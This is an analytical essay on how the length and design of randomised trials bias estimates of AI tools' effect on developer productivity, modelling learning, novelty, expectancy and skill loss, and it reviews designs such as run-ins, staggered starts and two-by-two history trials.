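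Counting permanent reactions in T instead of E is a choice. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts who run such trials, points out that the behaviour expectations produce can be treated as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI.

### The average over a trial

Suppose participants do tasks at a steady rate from week 0 to week H, and the analysis pools them all. The trial then estimates the average of D(t) over that period, which is the integral of D(t) from 0 to H, divided by H. T and E are constant, so averaging leaves them unchanged. For a term that fades as exp(−t/k), the average is

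m(k) = (1/H) ∫ exp(−t/k) dt = (k/H) × (1 − exp(−H/k)).

Putting the terms together gives

average D = T + E − U·m(8) + N·m(4) + A·(1 − m(52)).

For a four-week trial, m(8) is 2 × (1 − exp(−0.5)) = 0.787, so the trial records 79% of the initial unfamiliarity. This table shows how much of each term enters the average:

| Trial length | T and E | U | N | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 100% | 79% | 63% | 4% |
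| 13 weeks | 100% | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 100% | 30% | 15% | 21% |
| 52 weeks | 100% | 15% | 8% | 37% |

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, call a function like D(t) an effect curve. They distinguish the curve's average over a period from its value at one moment and from the level at which it flattens out. They also warn against carelessly comparing averages from two studies of the same treatment, because the studies may cover different periods.

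Becker and colleagues' regression estimates this kind of average with the sign reversed, because it models time instead of speed. Their developers finished most tasks in the first two months, so the early weeks have more weight in the estimate than in the formula.

### Three invented tools

The first tool is useful but hard to learn. The second is exciting but has no lasting effect. The third is the same as the second, except that relying on it erodes unaided skill.

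| Tool | T | U | N | E | A | Average D, 4 weeks | Average D, 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.288 |
| Exciting | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| Skill-eroding | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.147 |

For the hard-to-learn tool, the four-week figure is 0.30 + 0.03 − 0.30 × 0.787 + 0.05 × 0.632 = 0.126. For the exciting tool, it is 0.07 − 0.05 × 0.787 + 0.15 × 0.632 = 0.125. Skill loss adds less than 0.01 (0.20 × 0.037) in a four-week trial and 0.074 (0.20 × 0.368) in a year-long one.

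Converted to time savings, the results are:

| Tool | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | 11.8% | 17.8% | 22.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Exciting | 11.8% | 8.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Skill-eroding | 12.5% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 0% |

A four-week trial gives the same estimate, 11.8%, for the hard-to-learn tool, which will save practised users a quarter of their time, and for the exciting tool, which will save them nothing. The average D rises from 0.09 in the first week to 0.16 in the fourth for the hard-to-learn tool, and falls from 0.16 to 0.10 for the exciting one. But with as much noise per task as in Becker and colleagues' trial, reliably telling these trends apart would take roughly 6,000 tasks, and that trial had 246.

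The skill-eroding tool is the most misleading of the three because its benefit looks modest and dependable. Its measured time saving stays between 10% and 14% whether the trial lasts a month or a year, but novelty produces much of the early figure and skill loss produces about half of the later one. By the end of the year, people take about 13% longer without AI than they did at the start, and having AI gives them no lasting benefit.

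A longer trial removes most of the error from unfamiliarity and novelty, but it lets the error from skill loss grow and does not change the error from expectancy, E. The year-long estimate for the hard-to-learn tool is close to the true value of 0.30 partly by luck, because the error from remaining unfamiliarity (−0.046) offsets the errors from expectancy (+0.03) and novelty (+0.004). After about 73 weeks the average would pass 0.30 and continue towards 0.33.

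One average cannot determine the five unknowns T, U, N, E and A, because infinitely many combinations of them produce the same figure. Weekly results over a long enough trial could in principle separate U, N and A, because each follows a different curve. T and E appear only as a sum in this model, so a longer trial cannot separate them.

### When teams start at different times

Some trials do not estimate even the average effect. In a stepped-wedge trial, for example, a company may give a tool to one team after another in random order until every team has it. The usual analysis assumes that the full effect arrives at once and then stays constant. Kenny and colleagues proved that, if the effect changes with length of use, this analysis estimates a weighted sum of the effects at each stage of use, in which some weights can be negative.

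If four groups of teams switch one period apart, and lasting differences between teams account for half of the variation in their average results, Kenny and colleagues' formula gives the effect in the first period of use a weight of 0.9 and the effects in the next three periods weights of 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15. For the hard-to-learn tool with four-week periods, D is 0.166, 0.226, 0.266 and 0.290 at the end of each period. The analysis would return about 0.16, lower than all four values of D.

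This happens because the analysis partly compares teams that have just started with teams that started earlier. If the earlier teams are still improving, the analysis treats some of their improvement as a general trend and subtracts it. With effects of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the same weights give −0.035, so the tool would appear to slow teams down even though it never did.

### The direction of each bias

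In the next table, "too large" means that the trial makes AI look better than its lasting effect.

| Source of bias | Term | Measured speedup | In a longer trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the tool | U | Too small | Shrinks |
| Extra effort because the tool is new | N | Too large | Shrinks |
| Wasteful experimenting because the tool is new | N, if negative | Too small | Shrinks |
| Overuse of AI because of the trial | E, if negative | Too small | Unknown |
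| Discouragement in the no-AI condition | E | Too large | Unknown |
| Extra striving in the no-AI condition | E, if negative | Too small | Probably shrinks as people tire |
| Skill atrophy | A | Too large | Grows |
| Learning from AI that speeds up unaided work | A, if negative | Too small | Grows |
| Secret use of a helpful AI in the no-AI condition | None | Too small | Unknown |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same directions for the effects of discouragement and extra striving, which it calls resentful demoralization and compensatory rivalry. Both can occur in the same trial. If discouragement adds 0.10 to D and striving subtracts 0.07, E is 0.03, as for the hard-to-learn tool. A small E therefore does not mean that people hardly reacted to their condition.

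The guidelines seem to get the direction of one bias wrong. In their dropout example, the people who struggle most without AI leave the trial, so the remaining no-AI group is more skilled. The guidelines say this inflates the apparent effect of AI, but a more skilled comparison group would make AI look less helpful.

### What the model leaves out

The model's fading rates are guesses, and the results depend on them. If unfamiliarity with the hard-to-learn tool took 26 weeks instead of 8 to fade by 63%, a year-long trial would record a time saving of 18.5% instead of 25.0%. The number of weeks is also only a rough measure of practice.

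Expectations probably change with experience too. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial were almost as optimistic at the end as at the start, so treating E as constant may be reasonable for a few months. But people can get used to losing a tool, or come to resent losing it more, even if their beliefs about it stay the same. If the expectancy effect of the exciting tool faded as fast as its novelty, the year-long time saving would be 0.9% instead of 7.1%. If the effect grew slowly, the growth would look like skill loss.

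A bigger problem is that the comparison depends on who does the work without AI, which the model leaves out. The A term disappears if a trial randomises people and the no-AI group has never relied on AI, but it stays if the trial randomises tasks, because the same people then work in both conditions.

Randomising tasks also changes the speed of these processes. Someone who uses AI on half of their tasks gets half the practice with it. If unfamiliarity then takes twice as long to fade, the four-week time saving from the hard-to-learn tool falls from 11.8% to 9.2%. The no-AI tasks also give them practice working unaided, so those skills should atrophy more slowly than in someone who uses AI for everything. A technique that a developer learns from AI can speed up a later no-AI task, which makes the tool look less useful than it was.

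A short trial avoids the error from atrophy only if participants start it with their skills intact. Suppose instead that they have used the skill-eroding tool for a year before a four-week trial that randomises tasks. Novelty and unfamiliarity have gone by then, but about 65% of the eventual skill loss has occurred. The average D is 0.07 + 0.20 × 0.646 = 0.199, so the trial would estimate a time saving of 18.1% from a tool with no lasting effect.

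### When the tool changes during the trial

The model assumes that participants use the same tool throughout, which is hard to guarantee with AI. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, during Becker and colleagues' trial. In the recordings they labelled, developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23% of the tasks that allowed AI, and two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 25% and 34%. METR's second trial let developers use the latest tools, so later tasks probably involved newer models.

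An upgrade can look exactly like learning. Take the exciting tool, which has no lasting effect, and suppose that in week 10 its maker replaces the model behind it with a better one that adds 0.265 to D from then on. Over a trial of H weeks, this adds 0.265 × (1 − 10/H) to the average. The time savings are then:

| Trial length | Hard-to-learn tool, never upgraded | Exciting tool, upgraded in week 10 |
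|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 13 weeks | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 weeks | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| 52 weeks | 25.0% | 25.0% |

In the upgraded case, nearly all of the growth from 11.8% after a month to 25.0% after a year came from the new model, and the original version gave no benefit even to a practised user. Organisers who saw those two figures would probably conclude that people had learned to use the tool. Week-by-week results would jump suddenly instead of rising gradually, but 246 tasks spread over a year is only about five a week, far too few to detect the jump.

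The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because gains from learning stop once users have mastered the tool, whereas further upgrades may bring further gains. They also imply different decisions, since training staff helps only if inexperience was the problem.

*Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) describes the difficulty of separating learning from upgrades. Learning depends on exposure time, the time since a person or team started using the treatment, while the effect of an upgrade depends on calendar time. If all participants start in the same week, exposure time and calendar time advance together, and their effects can't be separated by analyzing the trend. Staggered starts remove this overlap, but the analysis still has to use the right measure of time. The paper shows that a model that assumes the treatment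 effect changes with one measure can give an average effect with the wrong sign when the effect changes with the other.

If an upgrade reaches all AI users at once, the comparison with the no-AI condition can still be valid. Paskov and colleagues note that the trial then measures the effect of having access to a changing system over a certain period. A company may want to know that effect for the past year, but it is not the lasting effect of any particular model. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, people in the AI condition are not all using the same system at the same time. Both problems are more likely in longer trials.

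Organisers may not notice an upgrade. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun refusing far more requests while the team was designing its experiment. A change like that would lower the measured speedup and could be mistaken for fading enthusiasm. After a real upgrade, renewed excitement and relearning can make the jump in D larger or smaller at first than it will be later.

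An assistant that remembers earlier conversations adapts to its user, so it can change without a new release. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that after hundreds of exchanges, two people in the same AI condition may be using functionally different systems. This adaptation, like learning, depends on how long each person has used the assistant. Staggering participants' start dates would therefore separate it from the effect of an upgrade, but not from the user's own improvement.

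## Trial designs that can separate the effects

Organisers can separate the effects of unfamiliarity, novelty and lost skill by controlling when each participant starts using AI, how long they use it and when they stop. Expectancy effects are harder to remove this way. Every design below costs more than a short trial, and most need participants who will work for weeks without AI.

### Run-in periods

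In a run-in period, participants first practise with the tool, and the main estimate excludes that time. A long enough run-in removes most of the initial unfamiliarity and novelty. In the model of trial length, a four-week trial gave the same time saving, 11.8%, for the hard-to-learn tool and for the exciting tool with no lasting effect. With an eight-week run-in, four weeks of measurement gave 21.9% for the hard-to-learn tool and 6.6% for the exciting one, closer to their lasting effects of 25.9% and zero. Most of the 6.6% is the expectancy effect, which a run-in does not affect.

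A run-in depends on participants practising with the tool. Someone who opens it twice in eight weeks is still a beginner, so it is safer to measure the run-in in hours of use than in weeks. If organisers pay for the time, eight full-time weeks at $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second trial, would cost $16,000 per developer.

The timing of random assignment also matters. If organisers assign people after everyone has practised with AI, the no-AI group consists of people who have just lost a tool. If they assign people first and only the AI group practises, the no-AI group keeps its usual way of working, but the AI group alone may lose people who dislike the tool. Organisers should keep measuring those people and count them in the AI group.

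### Staggered start dates

Random start dates separate practice from model upgrades, because people with different amounts of practice then use the same model on the same day.

Suppose one group starts in week 0 and another in week 12, when the new model also arrives. The table shows their weekly output, with 100 as the level without AI.

| | Week 4 | Week 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Early starters | 105 (4 weeks of practice, old model) | 130 (16 weeks of practice, new model) |
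| Late starters | 100 (no AI yet) | 115 (4 weeks of practice, new model) |

The early starters' output grew by a factor of 130/105, or 1.24. Comparing people with four weeks of practice on each model gives the part due to the upgrade, 115/105 = 1.10. Comparing the two groups in week 16, when both have the new model, gives the part due to practice, 130/115 = 1.13. The two factors multiply to 130/105, so together they account for all the growth.

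The upgrade figure also includes anything else that changed between week 4 and week 16. A third group that still has no AI in week 16 can correct for this. If its output rose from 100 to 104 because the work got easier, the upgrade figure falls from 1.10 to about 1.05. The practice figure may also be biased, because late starters may still be excited in their fourth week and early starters may carry over habits from the old model. Weekly measurements after week 16 would show whether the gap between early and late starters closes.

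A staggered-start design depends on late starters working as usual until they get the tool. Because they know it is coming, they may save suitable work for it or use it in secret. Most developers and AI researchers also started using AI long ago, so for them organisers can only stagger access to a new model. An AI company could do this fairly easily by giving a random half of its researchers each new model a month early. That would separate the effect of learning to use the new model from the effect of the model being better, but it would not show what AI adds compared with no AI.

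### Alternating periods with and without AI

Each participant can also work for, say, two weeks with AI and two weeks without, in random order. Like randomising tasks, this compares people with themselves, which removes much of the noise. The longer periods give them time to settle. If work without AI is slow on the first day but back to normal by the tenth, the slowness came from disruption rather than lost skill.

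The usual analysis assumes that one period does not affect the next. Suppose tasks take ten hours without AI and eight with it, but eleven without it just after two weeks of AI use. People who have AI in the second period take ten hours and then eight, while people who have it in the first take eight and then eleven. The average without AI is 10.5 hours, so S is −24%, compared with −20% for people who have not yet used AI. If people instead learn from the AI and need only nine hours afterwards, S is −16%.

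Comparing only the first periods gives −20% in either case, but then the trial compares different people and loses its main advantage. Organisers can also leave the first few days of every period out of the analysis. That removes the effect of brief disruption, but a technique someone has learned does not wear off in a few days.

A developer who knows that AI will be back on Monday may leave an awkward job until then. Fixed tasks or unannounced switches would prevent this, but participants may find unannounced switches hard to accept. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this figure as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously. It has considered taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that the question is no longer hypothetical.

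### Long-term comparison groups

A company could ask a randomly chosen group of employees to work without AI for a year while everyone else uses it. This is the most direct way to measure the lasting effect, because by the end the AI users are practised and have lost their early excitement, and the comparison group has kept its skill at working without AI. If most employees had used AI before the year began, the comparison group would first need time to recover any skill it had lost.

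Keeping a group of employees without AI for a year is expensive. If people really valued AI at 29% of their pay all year, compensating someone who earns $150,000 would take $43,500. If AI raises output by 30%, the company also loses 23% of what that person would have produced with it. People may leave the group or use AI secretly, and colleagues with AI would keep sending them AI-written code. A comparison group outside the company would avoid some of these problems, but it would do different work.

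A company might find it easier to keep a randomly chosen group on last year's model. Like other comparisons between versions, this would measure only the newer model's extra benefit.

### Putting both groups in the same condition

Researchers at Google developed a more precise way to measure the effects of long exposure. They wanted to know whether users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that a long comparison of two ad systems did not answer this because the systems showed different ads, which affected clicks directly. This direct effect was often much larger than any change in users' habits, and it varied with the season and with other updates.

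Their solution has three steps:

1. Show both groups the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. Show the groups different ads, usually for about three months.
3. Show both groups the same ads again.

In the last step the ads no longer differ, so any remaining difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from the earlier ads' effect on users. Based on such results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

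The last step produces a result only after the exposure has ended. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore also drew a new group each day from users who normally saw the old ads, showed them the new ads for that day only, and compared them with users who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. Users' habits approached a new level roughly exponentially. This design would be hard to copy in an AI trial, because it would require new people without AI experience every week, and a developer may learn something lasting from a single day with an AI agent.

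Borg (2025) used similar logic to study code instead of people. Participants first extended a web application, some with AI and some without. New participants then developed the resulting code further without AI. There was no clear evidence that AI use in the first phase affected work in the second. The same method could help an AI company tell whether its staff are slow without AI because they have lost skill or because AI-written code is hard to work on by hand.

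### A two-by-two example

To apply Google's method to an AI assistant, organisers randomly assign people to several months with or without AI. They then randomly split each group again, so that half of it works with AI and half without. Suppose average weekly output in this final stage is:

| | AI now | No AI now |
|---|---|---|
| AI history | 130 | 90 |
| No AI history | 110 | 100 |

Everyone in the first column now has the same tool, so the ratio 130/110 = 1.18 is the learning gain. Months of use have made people 18% more productive with AI. Nobody in the second column has the tool, and the ratio there is 90/100 = 0.90, so the same months of use have made people 10% less productive without it.

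The table also gives three speedups, each of which answers a different question.

| Comparison | Speedup | Time saved | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130/90 | 1.44 | 31% | How much do practised users gain from having AI instead of losing it now? |
| 110/100 | 1.10 | 9% | How much does AI help people who have just started using it? |
| 130/100 | 1.30 | 23% | How much more do practised users produce than people who never came to rely on AI? |

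Only the last of these estimates the lasting effect. It can be reached from either of the others:

130/100 = (110/100) × (130/110) = (130/90) × (90/100).

A trial with newcomers doesn't measure the gain from learning to use AI. In a trial that takes AI away from practised users, their loss of skill inflates AI's measured benefit. If a company ran the newcomers' trial one year and the practised users' trial the next, its measured speedup would rise from 1.10 to 1.44, a factor of 1.31. Learning accounts for a factor of 1.18. The remaining factor of 1.11 (100/90) comes from slower work without AI and doesn't increase what people produce with it.

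The labels "learning gain" and "skill loss" are slightly too simple, because developers notice when they gain or lose an assistant, whereas Google's users probably never noticed when the ads changed. If excitement raised the newcomers' output from 105 to 110, the true learning gain is 130/105, or 1.24. Developers' output of 90 after they lose the assistant may reflect disruption and disappointment as well as lost skill. If it rises to 98 after a month without AI, most of the drop was temporary.

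The random assignment of histories is essential. If organisers simply recruited heavy users and non-users, 130/110 could reflect talent and 90/100 could reflect the kind of people who avoid AI. It also makes the trial large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% skill loss, each group needs about

n = 2σ² × (2.8/δ)²

people, where σ is the spread of log output between people and δ is the size of the loss on the same scale. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.105, n is about 350, or 1,400 people in all four groups. If output measured before the trial explained three quarters of the differences between people, about 90 per group would be enough. That would still be more than six times the size of METR's second trial.

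### METR's six alternatives

After refusals and withheld tasks undermined its second trial, METR looked for other ways to measure how AI affects productivity. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lists six.

The first design is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. More people will agree to work without AI for a week than for months, and fewer will hold back tasks. But unfamiliarity and novelty affect the results most in a short trial of a new tool. In the model of trial length, one week of measurement gives a time saving of 8.8% for the hard-to-learn tool and 14.4% for the exciting one, so the exciting tool looks better even though it is useless. Participants may get more practice in an intensive week than in an ordinary one, which would reduce this distortion.

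Participants with several months of practice would largely avoid the problem, but their week without AI would include all the disruption of losing it. Organisers could reduce that disruption by paying them to spend a few days without AI before the measured week. That would cost more and probably reduce the compliance that a short trial is supposed to improve.

*Fixed tasks* prevent developers from holding back work they would hate to do without AI. Organisers can also score whatever a person has finished by the deadline, so an abandoned task still counts. But the organisers, rather than the developers, then choose the tasks, and few people can know the code as well as METR's first participants knew theirs.

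METR also considers *randomising people instead of tasks*. Participants then don't have to decide whether to risk doing a particular task without AI, but sceptics and enthusiasts may react very differently to a whole trial without it. METR expects stronger selection effects among participants and less statistical power. The design still has a clear advantage for separating the effects, because the no-AI group can recover its old habits and the AI group can practise all the time.

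*Observational data* include the heavy users who refuse to take part in trials. METR (2026) estimated from coding-agent transcripts that seven of its technical staff saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with the agent in January 2026. It calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain because people choose which tasks to give the agent. Records from many users can show how output changes after adoption, but not what the same people would have done without AI. It can also be unclear who used AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, warns that inferring AI use from indirect signals produces errors in both directions.

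Questionnaires are cheap and can be used inside AI companies, but they measure perceived speedup. METR hopes that careful questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, will be more informative. Its survey report also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a colleague's gains more soberly, and surveying the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with what they later report. Even if answers about speedup are biased, questionnaires are a good way to record exposure history and expectations.

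METR's last option is *evaluations*, which test AI agents working alone. Because no human takes part, inexperience, enthusiasm and lost skill do not affect the result, but it also does not show how much a researcher gains. METR still publishes such tests, and in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Organisers of a human trial could also run a small fixed evaluation every week, since a sudden change in the score could reveal an unannounced change to the model.

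### Trials since February 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that used a fixed AI research task. Every participant had to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Participants had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

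Everyone gets an AI in this design, so it avoids refusals to work without one, and nobody's unaided skill matters directly. It measures the step from one model to the next on one task, so the 1.8 cannot be compared with speedups over working without AI. Practice can still distort the result: if participants had months of experience with the older model and little with the newer one, the lasting difference could be larger than 1.8. Excitement about the new model would instead inflate the figure.

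A much larger trial did include people without AI. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. They randomised 6,806 employees, 849 to work without AI, 2,977 with a weaker AI and 2,980 with a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants would have two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests would score their code. The registration reports no results.

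The plan combines three of METR's ideas: a short experiment, fixed tasks and randomisation of people. The firm removed existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned only their own condition when they logged in, so they could not prepare for it or turn it down in advance. They did know whether they had AI, and those without it were working on their first day since losing it, when disruption is probably greatest.

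Bennett and colleagues also measured each participant's knowledge and use of AI beforehand, and predicted that AI would help experienced users more. A larger gain among them could come from greater skill with AI or from weaker work without it. If experienced AI users in the no-AI group score worse than less experienced users with the same coding knowledge, that would suggest skill loss or disruption from working without AI, though the trial did not randomize AI experience.

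Two other choices affect the size of the result. The team dropped tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the trial leaves out work on which AI might save the most time. The team also assigned no non-coders to the no-AI group and instead assumed they would score zero without AI. This is sensible if non-coders cannot program at all, but it exaggerates AI's benefit if some could have solved a few tasks.

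The most direct recent evidence from inside an AI company is observational. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such an estimate does not depend on volunteers willing to work without AI. However, because it concerns a whole company's progress, it cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of more practised staff, and it does not measure how fast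 staff would now work unaided.

### What a report of such a trial should state

In the two-by-two example, "AI saves 31% of the time" and "AI saves 9% of the time" both correctly describe the same tool. A reader can tell why they differ only if the report describes the participants and their prior experience. Studies also define productivity differently. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

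The following list is a proposal drawn from the evidence on developers and from the designs above. It is not an existing standard.

- Exposure history: how long and how heavily participants used AI before the trial, and when they last worked without it. This shows whether the result resembles 110/100 or 130/90. "Experienced with AI" is too vague, since METR's survey respondents averaged 19 months of using AI for programming but only 7 months with agents. Chan and colleagues want reports to specify participants' research skill, which matters separately. It also helps to describe the people who refused to take part.

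- Practice time: hours with the exact tool, including any run-in. If a tool shows no benefit after five hours, users may simply need longer, whereas no benefit after 500 hours counts heavily against the tool. Logs are better than memory here, since one developer's misreported hours distorted the early result for experienced Cursor users in METR's first trial.

- Effect by week: separate estimates by time since first use and by calendar date, with their uncertainty and the number of people remaining. A 10% saving that is growing suggests a different future from a 10% saving that is shrinking. If only keen users remain in the later weeks, growth may mean nothing.

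- Expectations before assignment: each participant's forecast with and without AI, recorded before they know their condition. If optimists are slower with AI, as in early 2025, low expectations cannot explain it. If only people with high hopes are faster, part of the speedup may be an expectancy effect.

- Felt and measured speedup: both figures for the same people and tasks, in the same units. The report should also say whether participants judged the tasks they would have done anyway or those they chose because they had AI. More pairs of this kind would show whether the large gap of early 2025 was typical, and so whether anyone can correct a company's survey figures.

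- Tool versions: the model, the software around it, the settings and the date of every change. One participant in METR's first trial, in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found it plausible that AI had slowed them down at the time but much harder to believe of the models that came out a few months later. Without dates, an upgrade can pass for learning. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) makes a related complaint about earlier comparisons of coding agents, which mix up the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

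- Blinding: what participants, graders and analysts each knew, and when they learned it. A quality score from graders who knew which work involved AI may partly reflect their opinion of AI. The report should state how often blinded graders guessed the condition correctly, and whether participants knew the hypothesis or what the other groups received.
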